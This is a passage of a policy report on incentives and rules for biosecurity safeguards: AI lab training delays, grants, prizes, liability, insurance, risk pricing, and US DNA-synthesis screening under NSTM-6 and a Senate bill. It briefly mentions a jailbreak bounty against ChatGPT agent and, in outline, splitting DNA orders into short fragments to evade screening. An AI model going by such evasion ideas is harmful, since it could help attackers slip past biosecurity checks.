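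Amodei announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The company wanted to protect its model weights better and do more work on making the model's behaviour match human values, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considered a delay of at least six weeks substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

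The delay shows that a company can take a step alone that sets it back, but also that such steps are likely to be limited while competitors are close. Anthropic kept selling its best models and continued smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time. For anything larger, Amodei wanted legislation that would include mandatory testing for biological and other dangers. He argued that only a law could ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal for flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

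Most of this debate is about losing control of AI. A slower race would help with biological misuse only indirectly, by giving companies more time to test models and build better classifiers. The case for coordination is strongest for safeguards that take months to put in place, such as securing model weights against well-funded thieves, and weaker for classifiers that several companies already run.

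### Competition, disagreement or publicity?

By its own account, Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge partly because of competition. Competition may also explain why open-weights developers have such weak safeguards, and why Anthropic's plans fall short of its own recommendations for the most dangerous models. But competition alone would have led Anthropic to abandon its strict refusals, and it would not explain why refusals rose so much between generations of Google's and OpenAI's models. Companies also answer to regulators and to their own employees, whose influence is hard to separate from concern about harm.

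Honest disagreement about risk explains some of the remaining differences. Companies set different thresholds, and even people who want a slowdown disagree about how much is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. Amodei seems to think much less would be enough. A company that agrees with Amodei can therefore sincerely regard a six-week delay as serious caution, while an equally sincere critic who agrees with Lifland will find it inadequate.

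A third possibility is that companies adopt safeguards because looking safe is good for business. Anthropic's shares had been trading for eleven days when Amodei announced the delay, and they rose 7 percent that day, or 8 percent according to the Financial Times, as cited by HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The rise is weak evidence that investors rewarded the delay, because the shares were also joining the MSCI global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can check either the original training date or the new one.

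Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, is better evidence that its safeguards hurt its business. In it, the company disclosed a training delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz also accepts that the company's strict biology filters and the Mythos delay were substantial sacrifices, though he is a frequent critic and thinks other considerations forced several of its safety decisions. Publicity may have made these choices easier, but it doesn't explain well why the company would use filters that drive paying scientists away.

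## Can money, liability or insurance make safety pay?

Governments, donors, customers and investors can change what a company gains or loses by adding a safeguard, without ordering it to add one. A company may decide against a safeguard because it costs too much, because it might drive customers to a rival, or because the people in charge have too little interest in preventing harm to strangers. Money that removes one of these obstacles often leaves the others in place.

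### Grants and free tools

A **grant** shifts the cost of a safeguard from the lab to taxpayers, donors or sometimes companies. OpenAI and Anthropic may supply up to two-thirds of the £300 million for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, so the lab will need firm rules to keep them from influencing what it studies or publishes.

Much smaller grants could pay for everyday screening. At the prices IFP cites, checking 10,000 new customers a year would cost a DNA supplier $140,400 with human reviewers or $11,800 with AI assistance. But even with a grant, the supplier would still lose customers who dislike the questions, and it might drop the checks once the money ran out. Some of the money would also go to suppliers that would have screened anyway, because donors can't easily tell which ones need it. Grants suit university labs better, because those labs have few customers to lose and mainly lack staff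 time.

When a tool is free to use, one payment can cover a whole industry. If a database of dangerous sequences cost $500,000 a year to maintain (an invented figure), 200 suppliers maintaining their own would spend $100 million a year in total, while a shared database would cost $500,000. SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism offer DNA suppliers this kind of saving.

However, suppliers don't have to use a free tool. In the two-supplier example, a supplier still gained $200 by skipping free screening, because the delays drove customers away. Shared software also needs continued funding for updates, because an attacker who finds a dangerous sequence it misses can order that sequence from any supplier using the same version.

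### Prizes and promised purchases

A prize pays only for a result, so the sponsor loses little if nobody succeeds. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found one jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical safety test. A reward like this attracts outsiders whom the company could not have hired. But it pays only for finding the weakness, and the company still has to repair it. Participants also had to keep their findings confidential, so a rival with the same weakness might never hear of it.

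An **advance purchase commitment** is a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard, which gives companies a reason to develop it before they have customers. In the best-known case, five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received $7 a dose at first and agreed in return to sell later doses for no more than $3.50. Critics objected that companies had already nearly finished developing the vaccines, so the money did more to expand supply than to produce new vaccines.

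A funder could use the same method for benchtop synthesizers. It might promise $2,000 for each of the first 1,000 machines sold with screening that independent testers fail to bypass, or $2 million in total. The standard would be hard to set, because manufacturers would collect the money for weak protection if it were too easy, and none would try to meet it if it were too hard. The payments would also end after 1,000 machines, and buyers may then go back to a cheaper model without the screening.

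### Buyers who insist on safeguards

A public agency or a drug company can refuse to buy from DNA suppliers that don't screen orders. The buyer then has to accept higher prices, slower delivery or a smaller choice of suppliers. US federal funding conditions on DNA purchases work similarly, but any large buyer can set its own rule.

Buyers with about a quarter of the market could be enough to make screening pay, even if most other customers still prefer speed. In the two-supplier example, screening became more profitable than skipping it once a supplier that screened alone attracted about 56 of the 100 orders. Suppose 26 orders come from customers who will buy only from a supplier that screens, if there is one, and the other 74 still split 60–40 in favour of the supplier that skips screening. The supplier that screens alone would then get about 56 orders.

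Buyers need a reliable way to tell which DNA suppliers screen their orders. Since 2014 the British government has required companies bidding for some of its contracts to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic computer security and originally cost about £300. At that price, a small company can easily get one, but the basic version relies on a questionnaire the company fills in itself. A DNA supplier could likewise overstate how well it screens, so a useful certificate would need to check screening with test orders.

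Purchasing preferences also put no pressure on a supplier whose customers are all indifferent to safeguards, and an attacker can order from that supplier. Frontier AI companies face a further problem because business customers may dislike strict biology filters more than they value them.

### Conditions set by investors

Investors can make funding conditional on how a company behaves, and the company's owners then bear the cost through lower profits. Such conditions can be powerful. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised its corporate structure by the end of the year. It did so that October.

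SoftBank's condition concerned corporate structure, and public examples of a similar condition on biological safeguards are hard to find. Stock market investors don't seem to require such safeguards either. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it warned that its insurance might not cover the harm its models could cause. Investors still reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, which adds that the warnings received far less attention than the demand for shares.

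Shareholders have limited reason to worry about a catastrophe, because they share in all the profits from a risky product but can lose no more than they paid for their shares. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies has more reason to worry, since a pandemic would hurt most of them, but it may own too little of any one company to influence it. Directors may feel more personal pressure. Anthropic disclosed that insurance protecting its directors and officers from lawsuits was becoming more expensive (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). University labs have no shareholders, so shareholder pressure doesn't apply to them.

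### Why liability is weakest for the worst disasters

Liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. A lab that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, and no regulator has to tell it how. But a lab can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent accidents that could cost far more than that.

Consider an invented lab with $50 million in assets and a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm.

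- The expected harm to society is $1 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $1 million a year.
- The lab's own expected loss is $50 million ÷ 1,000,000 = $50 a year.

A measure that costs $200,000 a year and halves the risk is worth $500,000 a year to society but $25 to the lab. Even if the courts always found the culprit and awarded full damages, the lab would have no financial reason to pay for the measure. Lawyers call such a lab "judgment-proof" because a court can order it to pay but cannot collect the money.

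Large AI companies are less judgment-proof than small labs. If a company had $500 billion to lose, halving the same one-in-a-million annual risk would save it $250,000 a year on average, so the $200,000 measure would be worth buying. But its managers would have to take a one-in-a-million chance seriously, which many people don't do.

Courts also have to connect the harm to the company. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Sellers reports that its insurance did not cover the full amount. In that case, writers could identify their books and the company that copied them, but a biological attack may leave much less evidence. The attacker could have used several AI models, a published paper and DNA from more than one supplier, and each company could argue that its contribution made no difference.

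Even a known source may escape liability if the law requires proof of negligence. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease spread from a research site at Pirbright in England because of poorly maintained drains. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that a specific party had been negligent. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. The losses could have been much greater, as an outbreak of the same disease in 2001 had cost about £8 billion.

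Lawmakers could remove this defence by making labs strictly liable, so that they pay for harm they cause even if nobody proves carelessness. Strict liability would have helped at Pirbright. It would help less with deliberate misuse, where people often dispute whose product the attacker used and how much it mattered. Farquhar and colleagues warn that vague liability for misuse could also deter scientists from legitimate research.

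Liability can discourage DNA suppliers from keeping careful records, because the records that help investigators trace an attack can also help victims sue the supplier. A law could counter this by requiring records and treating missing ones as evidence against the supplier.

It is not yet clear how far AI companies' liability extends. A 1996 US law known as Section 230 largely protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. AI companies may get less protection because their models help create the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers specialising in AI, who gain if companies believe such warnings and buy their protection, told the newspaper that the biggest developers were building up potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

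### Legal protection for firms that meet a standard

A government can offer companies protection from lawsuits if they meet a safety standard. Companies then know in advance what they have to do, but victims or taxpayers bear the costs that the companies no longer pay. US vaccine makers have had this kind of protection since the 1980s. Manufacturers that follow the rules avoid most lawsuits. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents finances a fund that has paid out more than $5 billion in compensation.

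This reward matters only to the extent that a lab or company fears being sued. The hypothetical lab expects liability to cost it $50 a year, so complete protection would be worth at most $50 a year to it. Protection could be worth more to a large AI company or a well-known DNA supplier. But a company that meets the standard has no further legal reason to improve, even if attackers find a way around its safeguards the following month.

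Six AI companies have already accepted a possible basis for such a standard, a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026 that includes internal biosecurity controls and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). If Congress gave legal protection to companies that passed a demanding audit, their commitments would gain some commercial value.

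The government's latest move on liability concerns cybersecurity instead. In November 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, recommended that agencies be more lenient after cyber incidents. Press accounts differ on which companies would benefit:

- The task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences an AI-driven cyberattack had overwhelmed, reports Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*.
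- Agencies should limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. This version comes from Bloomberg, relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.
- Members discussed ways for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to an administration statement in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

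None of the recommendations Shorouk News reports concerns biology or insurance. They would change how agencies use their existing powers, but not the law. A DNA supplier or university lab would gain nothing from them by adding a biological safeguard.

At its first meeting, in October, President Trump's AI task force agreed to address biosecurity risks and to commission a report from the president's science advisers, but it did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The task force has 120 days from October 4 to make its recommendations, so they are due by about the start of February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that its head, Jay Clayton, has said developers are responsible when their products hack websites, though he was not discussing a person who uses a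 model to make a pathogen.

An earlier White House proposal could matter more for biological misuse. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). Using a chatbot to plan a biological attack would be one such unlawful use. States would keep their general powers to protect consumers and prevent fraud, so the limits of the protection are unclear. If it applied whether or not developers had good safeguards, it would remove an incentive to build them. The privacy group EPIC raises a similar concern about cybersecurity in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, which opposes a Senate proposal to limit the liability of major technology firms.

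### What compulsory insurance adds

Compulsory insurance is meant to solve the problem of the judgment-proof lab, which can't afford to compensate the people it harms. The lab pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays the victims if there is an accident. If safer labs pay lower premiums, a lab that reduces its risk saves money every year, even if it would never have had an accident.

The amount it saves depends on how much the policy covers. The table uses the same invented lab and assumes that the premium equals the insurer's expected payout.

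| Insurance cover | Yearly premium | Saved by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 | $25 |
| $1 billion | $1,000 | $500 |
| $10 billion | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $400 billion | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| $1 trillion | $1 million | $500,000 |

Cover of $1 billion raises the lab's stake to only about $1,000 a year. The $200,000 measure wouldn't pay for itself until the cover reached $400 billion. An insurer with a $1 billion policy also has little reason to demand the measure, because it would save only $500 a year in expected payouts, and even one day of inspection could cost more than that.

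Insurers do not sell policies on the scale needed. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

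Insurance works better for accidents that are more likely and less ruinous. Suppose a lab has a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of releasing an animal disease that would cause $500 million of damage, and that it also has $50 million in assets. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, but without insurance the lab's own expected loss is only $50,000. A $200,000 measure that halves the risk would reduce that loss by only $25,000. With full insurance, the same measure would cut the premium by $250,000, so the lab would profit from buying it. An outbreak like the one at Pirbright is much closer to this case than to a pandemic.

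The method has been used longest in nuclear power. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made the operators of private nuclear plants strictly liable and required them to buy as much insurance as the market offered. Operators now also share responsibility for more than $10 billion of further costs. Farquhar and colleagues point to two weaknesses. A cap on liability encourages companies to take too much risk, because somebody else pays for the worst accidents. And operators don't have to set aside their share of the $10 billion in advance, so one disaster could hurt the whole industry. Farquhar and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as a safer source of money. Investors in these bonds earn interest in normal years and lose their investment if the disaster happens.

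Many insurers are reducing their cover for AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has drafted three exclusions for generative AI. Two of them exclude bodily injury and property damage, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. These are the main harms a biological attack would cause. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, Bloomberg Law reports. A filing doesn't mean every policy contains the exclusion, but the filings show that many insurers want the option.

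Special AI policies fill only part of the gap. Some cover a named model only when the customer uses it for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. Both kinds might well exclude harm caused by a stranger who used a model to design a toxin. But the market is young, and cyberattack insurance developed after a similar period of exclusions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to help an AI insurance market grow.

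Even a small policy can be useful because, before selling it, the insurer often simulates how a system might fail. Hindustan Times describes this as a de facto audit. It may find weaknesses that are cheap to fix. But an insurer will concentrate on the losses it would have to cover, which are more likely to come from faulty business software than from a pandemic.

### Putting a price on dangerous research

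Farquhar and colleagues propose charging research projects upfront for their expected harm to the public. Their idea came out of the dispute over experiments in 2012 that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The US government later hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to compare the risks and benefits of such work. Gryphon estimated the risks in numbers but could describe the benefits only in words, because nobody knows in advance what an experiment will discover.

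The proposal avoids that comparison by pricing only the risk. Experts estimate how likely a project is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then convert the result into money. If they value a life at $10 million, for example, an outbreak that killed 100,000 people would count as $1 trillion of harm. The price becomes part of the project's budget, and scientific reviewers decide as usual whether the research is worth the total cost.

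Suppose reviewers consider two one-year proposals equally valuable. One needs $2 million and carries $1 million of expected harm, while the other needs $2.5 million and carries almost none. Under current rules, the first looks $500,000 cheaper. Once reviewers include the expected harm, it costs $3 million, so they would choose the safer project. They could still choose the riskier one if they expected much better science from it, whereas a ban would rule it out.

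Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to set the price of a lab's risk. A law could establish clear liability for accidents and require labs to buy insurance, with insurers setting the premium. Alternatively, a public body could assess the risk and charge the lab directly. The money could help pay for the assessments and for preparing for accidents and attacks.

The public charge is better suited to biosecurity because the lab pays beforehand, so nobody has to prove afterwards whose work an attacker used. It also doesn't depend on an insurer that could pay out $1 trillion. The hypothetical lab would pay $1 million a year, or $500,000 if it adopted the $200,000 measure, for a net saving of $300,000.

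The most serious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. If the true risk is one in a million but the assessors estimate one in ten million, the charge is only $100,000, and halving it saves less than the $200,000 measure costs. If they estimate one in 100,000, the charge is $10 million and may stop useful research. But the estimate does not have to be exact. In this example, the measure pays for itself whenever the estimated risk is above one in 2.5 million. Farquhar and colleagues add that insurers already price terrorism and other hard-to-estimate risks, and that an explicit number at least lets people argue about the assumptions behind it.

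They concede several other drawbacks:

- **Politics.** Labs would have a reason to press a public body for low estimates. A private insurer would lose money by giving in to such pressure.
- **Hidden accidents.** A lab may stop reporting near misses if a report raises its costs. Assessors could ignore recent accidents when they set the price, or the law could forbid insurers to raise premiums because of them.
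- **Cost to science.** The charge would take money from research budgets. Governments could raise those budgets to compensate, since they already pay for disasters through other departments.
- **Paperwork.** A separate assessment of every project would be slow. A government could restrict the charge to the most dangerous research and set one price for each category of work.
- **Research moving abroad.** Labs in countries without the charge would have an advantage. Leading journals could refuse some kinds of paper unless the scientists showed proof of insurance.

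*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), an earlier version of the proposal, also concentrated on gain-of-function research. The 2017 paper suggests that similar pricing could work in other fields. For DNA suppliers, the charge would have to be higher than the expected harm. In the two-supplier example, each unscreened order causes $5 of expected harm. If the charge were also $5 and the rival skipped screening, a supplier would earn $750 by skipping too (50 × $15) and only $720 by screening. A $5 charge accounts for the harm to the public but not for the orders that a supplier loses by screening alone. The charge would have to exceed $5.60 to make screening the better choice whatever the rival did. Someone would also have to find out which orders the suppliers had failed to screen.

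### Which obstacle does each instrument remove?

For each obstacle, the ranking below lists the most promising instrument first. It is a judgement based on the mechanisms and cases above, because nobody has compared these instruments in a trial on biological safeguards.

| Obstacle | Instruments, most promising first |
|---|---|
| The safeguard costs too much | 1. Free shared tools. 2. Grants. 3. Prizes and advance purchase commitments |
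| The safeguard drives customers away | 1. Purchasing preferences. 2. Advance purchase commitments, while they last |
| The lab has too little interest in preventing the harm | 1. A public charge for expected harm. 2. Strict liability with compulsory insurance. 3. Investor conditions. 4. Liability alone. 5. Legal protection for firms that meet a standard |

Free tools are the best way to lower the cost of safeguards, because one payment can help every supplier, including small ones that would never apply for a grant. Grants are still better for customer checks and for testing university models, because staff time is harder to share. Large buyers could act now, without a new law, to keep suppliers from losing customers over safeguards, if they had a certificate they could trust.

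The ranking in the third row is the least certain. A public charge is the only instrument there that could give a small lab a strong reason to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster, but it needs legislation and a credible estimate of the risk. Insurance would rank above a public charge for smaller accidents that investigators can trace. Liability alone ranks low because a small lab could not pay for a large disaster and the cause may stay hidden, though it could matter much more for a rich AI company whose role in an attack was clear. Investor conditions rank above liability only because a large investor can demand a safeguard before any harm occurs, and so far few seem to have done so.

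## What must DNA buyers and suppliers do under US rules, and what would a mandate add?

From October 2027, labs that take federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. No federal law requires suppliers to screen orders from everyone else. A Senate bill would require that screening and let the government penalise suppliers directly for failing to do it. The House has its own bill on the subject.

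### The 2024 rules and their replacement

Epstein and colleagues write that the government's policy before 2024 grew out of a series of reactions to events. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the first funding condition on April 29, 2024. From April 26, 2025, scientists funded by agencies such as the National Science Foundation would probably have to check that their supplier complied, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) told customers that the condition also applied to research abroad funded by a US agency.

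A supplier qualified by stating that it complied, either on its website or directly to the customer and the funding agency. *Providers* (2025), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists this statement as the first of a supplier's six duties. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron (formerly Blue Heron, an early screening company) posted one and promised to update it as soon as possible if it ever stopped complying, so buyers depended on the company to report its own lapses.

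On May 5, 2025, nine days after the rules took effect, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace them within 90 days. Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* quotes the order's requirement that the new version take a "commonsense approach" and encourage verifiable screening. OSTP missed the early August 2025 deadline by 15 months.

The order also called for legislative proposals within 180 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed this in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), because a condition on federal funding cannot bind buyers who receive none. ARI wanted Congress to give agencies clearer authority over DNA synthesis, and suggested adding it to the existing laws on dangerous pathogens as one option.

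During the wait, suppliers had reason to be unsure which rules applied. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the 2024 framework as already scrapped, while ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, said only that agencies would revise or replace it. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, treated a later stage of the framework as still due on October 13, 2026. The definition of a sequence of concern, which covered sequences resembling those of listed pathogens, would then also cover sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Suppliers can check resemblance against a list, but they need guidance to judge function, and the promised guidance had still not appeared on October 2.

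### What NSTM-6 requires

The White House issued the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026. The fullest public account comes from NTI, whose staff support the policy and want Congress to go further.

Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, including a partner who gets a share of someone else's grant, may buy DNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

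To qualify, a supplier must send orders of 50 nucleotides or more to a screener that NIST has verified. A screener is the software or service that decides whether an order contains a sequence of concern. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the standards for screening and for checking customers. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will then red-team screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

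The screener will report a flagged order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier will report any concern it cannot resolve. A supplier that wants to keep a good customer will therefore find it harder to ignore a flagged order. But flagged orders almost always have a legitimate use, so the FBI may receive many reports about ordinary research.

Benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. They can work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions NIST has verified. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, but NSTM-6 also controls what new machines make after they are sold.

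The policy ties buyers' compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so a university that knowingly breaks the rule while drawing grant money risks a fraud case. That law lets the government recover up to three times its loss and rewards whistleblowers who sue on the government's behalf. A lab that breaks the rule can also lose its funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives university administrators a strong reason to block purchases from uncertified suppliers.

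The government will phase in these duties over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The phase-in would therefore end around October 11, 2027.

### One gene, two buyers

Suppose a virologist at a state university orders a 1,500-nucleotide gene in November 2027. The gene comes from a virus on a federal control list, and a federal grant pays for her research.

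1. The university's purchasing office confirms that the supplier is certified.
2. The supplier sends the sequence to its screener. The screener recognises a sequence of concern and reports the order to the federal authorities.
3. The supplier confirms that the virologist works at the university and asks what she will do with the gene. If her answers satisfy the staff, they make it. If not, they report their unresolved concern.
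4. The supplier keeps the record until at least November 2035.

If her lab has a new benchtop synthesizer, the machine has to get a screener's authorisation before it makes the same gene.

A start-up with five employees, funded entirely by private investors, might order the same gene from a supplier that has no certificate and does not screen. The start-up can place the order and the supplier can fill it without either of them breaking NSTM-6. Nobody has to check the sequence, ask about its purpose, report the order or keep a record. Export controls and the ban on making smallpox virus without authorisation still apply, but neither penalises the failure to screen.

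If the start-up instead chooses a certified supplier, perhaps because it is cheaper or faster, the supplier will probably screen the order. NTI says, however, that certified suppliers are not required to screen privately funded customers. If the start-up wins a federal life sciences grant or joins a university's grant as a partner, it has to buy from certified suppliers, even though the gene is no more dangerous than before.

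### How far can the funding condition spread?

A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private labs has to decide whether to run one system or two. Suppose it fills 50 orders, 30 from federally funded labs and 20 from private ones. As in the earlier example, each order earns $20 before screening, and screening it costs $2.

If the supplier also screens private orders and no customer leaves, it pays an extra $40. If four of the 20 private customers leave to avoid the checks, it earns 16 × $18 = $288 from the rest, which is $112 less than the $400 it would earn from all 20 without screening.

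The supplier could avoid this cost by screening only federally funded orders, but it would have to establish who pays for each purchase. If it made a mistake, it could lose its certificate and the 30 × $18 = $540 it earns from federally funded labs. Screening everyone would be better if separating the two groups added more than about a 21 percent chance of losing the certificate, even if four customers left. If no customers left, the threshold would be about 7 percent. These numbers are invented, but the consortium members who screened shorter sequences than their protocol required did not seem to expect heavy losses. Many suppliers with mixed customers may therefore screen everyone.

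A supplier with only private customers has no federal business to protect. It would have to pay for certification and might lose customers to its rivals, so it will probably apply only if it hopes to sell to federally funded labs. NTI reports that the White House acknowledges in the policy's preamble that responsible firms have to compete against firms that skip safeguards. The policy also states that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but it provides no means of enforcing this.

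The rule could concentrate the danger at uncertified suppliers. Customers who dislike questions can move to them, and a person planning an attack has the strongest reason to do so. Federally funded buyers need a way to find out which suppliers are certified. Under the 2024 framework, Johns Hopkins published a list of suppliers that had attested to their own compliance. Anyone can compare such a list with the companies that advertise synthetic DNA to find those that are missing. A missing company may still screen its orders, but an attacker would have fewer companies to try.

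This conflicts with a goal that *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out for Sentinel Bio, which is for public policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A mandate covering the whole US market would ease the conflict, because a supplier missing from a list of certified companies could not legally sell in the country.

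By 2030, they also want more than 80 percent of companies that supply DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. The second target suits NIST's new testing role. The first is much harder to reach through a funding condition, since no more than about a fifth of suppliers had publicly committed to screening under earlier arrangements.

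### What experts doubt

According to 王, three scientists told *Science* that they welcomed the policy but saw gaps in it. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make DNA harder to misuse but finds some of its important terms vague.

Esvelt's main technical concern is the 50-nucleotide threshold. Someone could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them without any single supplier seeing the whole sequence. He also regrets that the rule covers only federally funded researchers, but hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers.

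Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules for benchtop synthesizers apply to new machines, so many older ones that labs already own will remain open to misuse. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old machines or exchange them for new ones. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it synthesized from scratch. She considers screening necessary but only one of several measures, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

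Esvelt says campus biosafety officers will have much more to do. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025), written by compliance specialists in Nevada, describes a shift in US policy from controlling organisms to controlling sequences. Offices used to inspecting labs with live pathogens must now also monitor purchases, including small orders a doctoral student might place online.

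The most serious doubt is whether NIST can do its part. Endy says it has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money, and the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". The other duties depend on NIST's work, so if it has not verified enough screeners by October 2027, few suppliers will be able to qualify. The government will then have to choose between delaying the rule and leaving scientists with too few places to buy DNA.

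NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* shows that it already had a programme on the subject in August 2026, and Hopkins describes NIST's tests of screening ability as maturing. But repeatedly testing every company that wants a certificate is a bigger job than developing a test.

NSTM-6 is an executive policy, so a future administration can revise it without Congress, just as Trump replaced the 2024 framework. The government also plans to review it at least every four years. A supplier deciding whether to invest in a better screening system therefore cannot be sure that the policy will last as long as the system.

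### What the Senate bill would change

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate bill, S. 3741. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) covers companies that make synthetic DNA or RNA and sell it to people in the United States, as well as companies that make or resell synthesizers for that market. The bill applies regardless of where the buyer's money comes from, so the start-up's supplier would have to screen its order, even if the supplier were abroad.

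The Secretary of Commerce would have a year after enactment to write the detailed rules and would have to update them at least every two years. The department would also keep the list of sequences of concern. Members of the public could suggest additions, and officials could provisionally add a newly discovered danger through an expedited procedure. NIST would develop the technical standards and evaluate screening methods.

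One provision would address Esvelt's concern about fragments by requiring suppliers to be able to send information about suspicious orders to a shared system, in a form that protects customers' privacy. The system would look for parts of the same dangerous sequence bought from different companies. It could still miss fragments that look too ordinary for any supplier to submit.

The bill would check suppliers' compliance through audits and red-teaming at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to correct the problem before losing its approved status. The Attorney General could sue a supplier that broke the rules or gave false information. A court could order the supplier to stop, or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. Both limits would rise with inflation.

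Whether $750,000 is enough to deter a supplier from skipping screening depends on the supplier's size and its chance of being caught. In the two-supplier example, a supplier with 50 orders gained $300 by being the only one to skip screening. A supplier a thousand times larger would gain $300,000. If being caught meant a single payment of $750,000, screening would be more profitable for that supplier only if it expected a more than 40 percent chance of being caught. The bill does not make clear whether the limit applies to each violation or to all of them together. A court order to stop selling without screening could be a greater threat to a large supplier than the damages.

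The bill requires less than NSTM-6 in some respects. It does not explicitly require companies to keep order records or to report suspicious customers to the police or the FBI. The Secretary of Commerce might require records anyway, since auditors could hardly check past orders without them, but the text leaves this open. The definition of a covered company mentions resellers of equipment but not resellers of DNA, so a DNA reseller that makes nothing itself could fall outside it. A US supplier that sells only to foreign customers would also fall outside it.

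The bill provides no money for NIST either. A law would make NIST's testing role more permanent, but Congress would still have to fund it separately.

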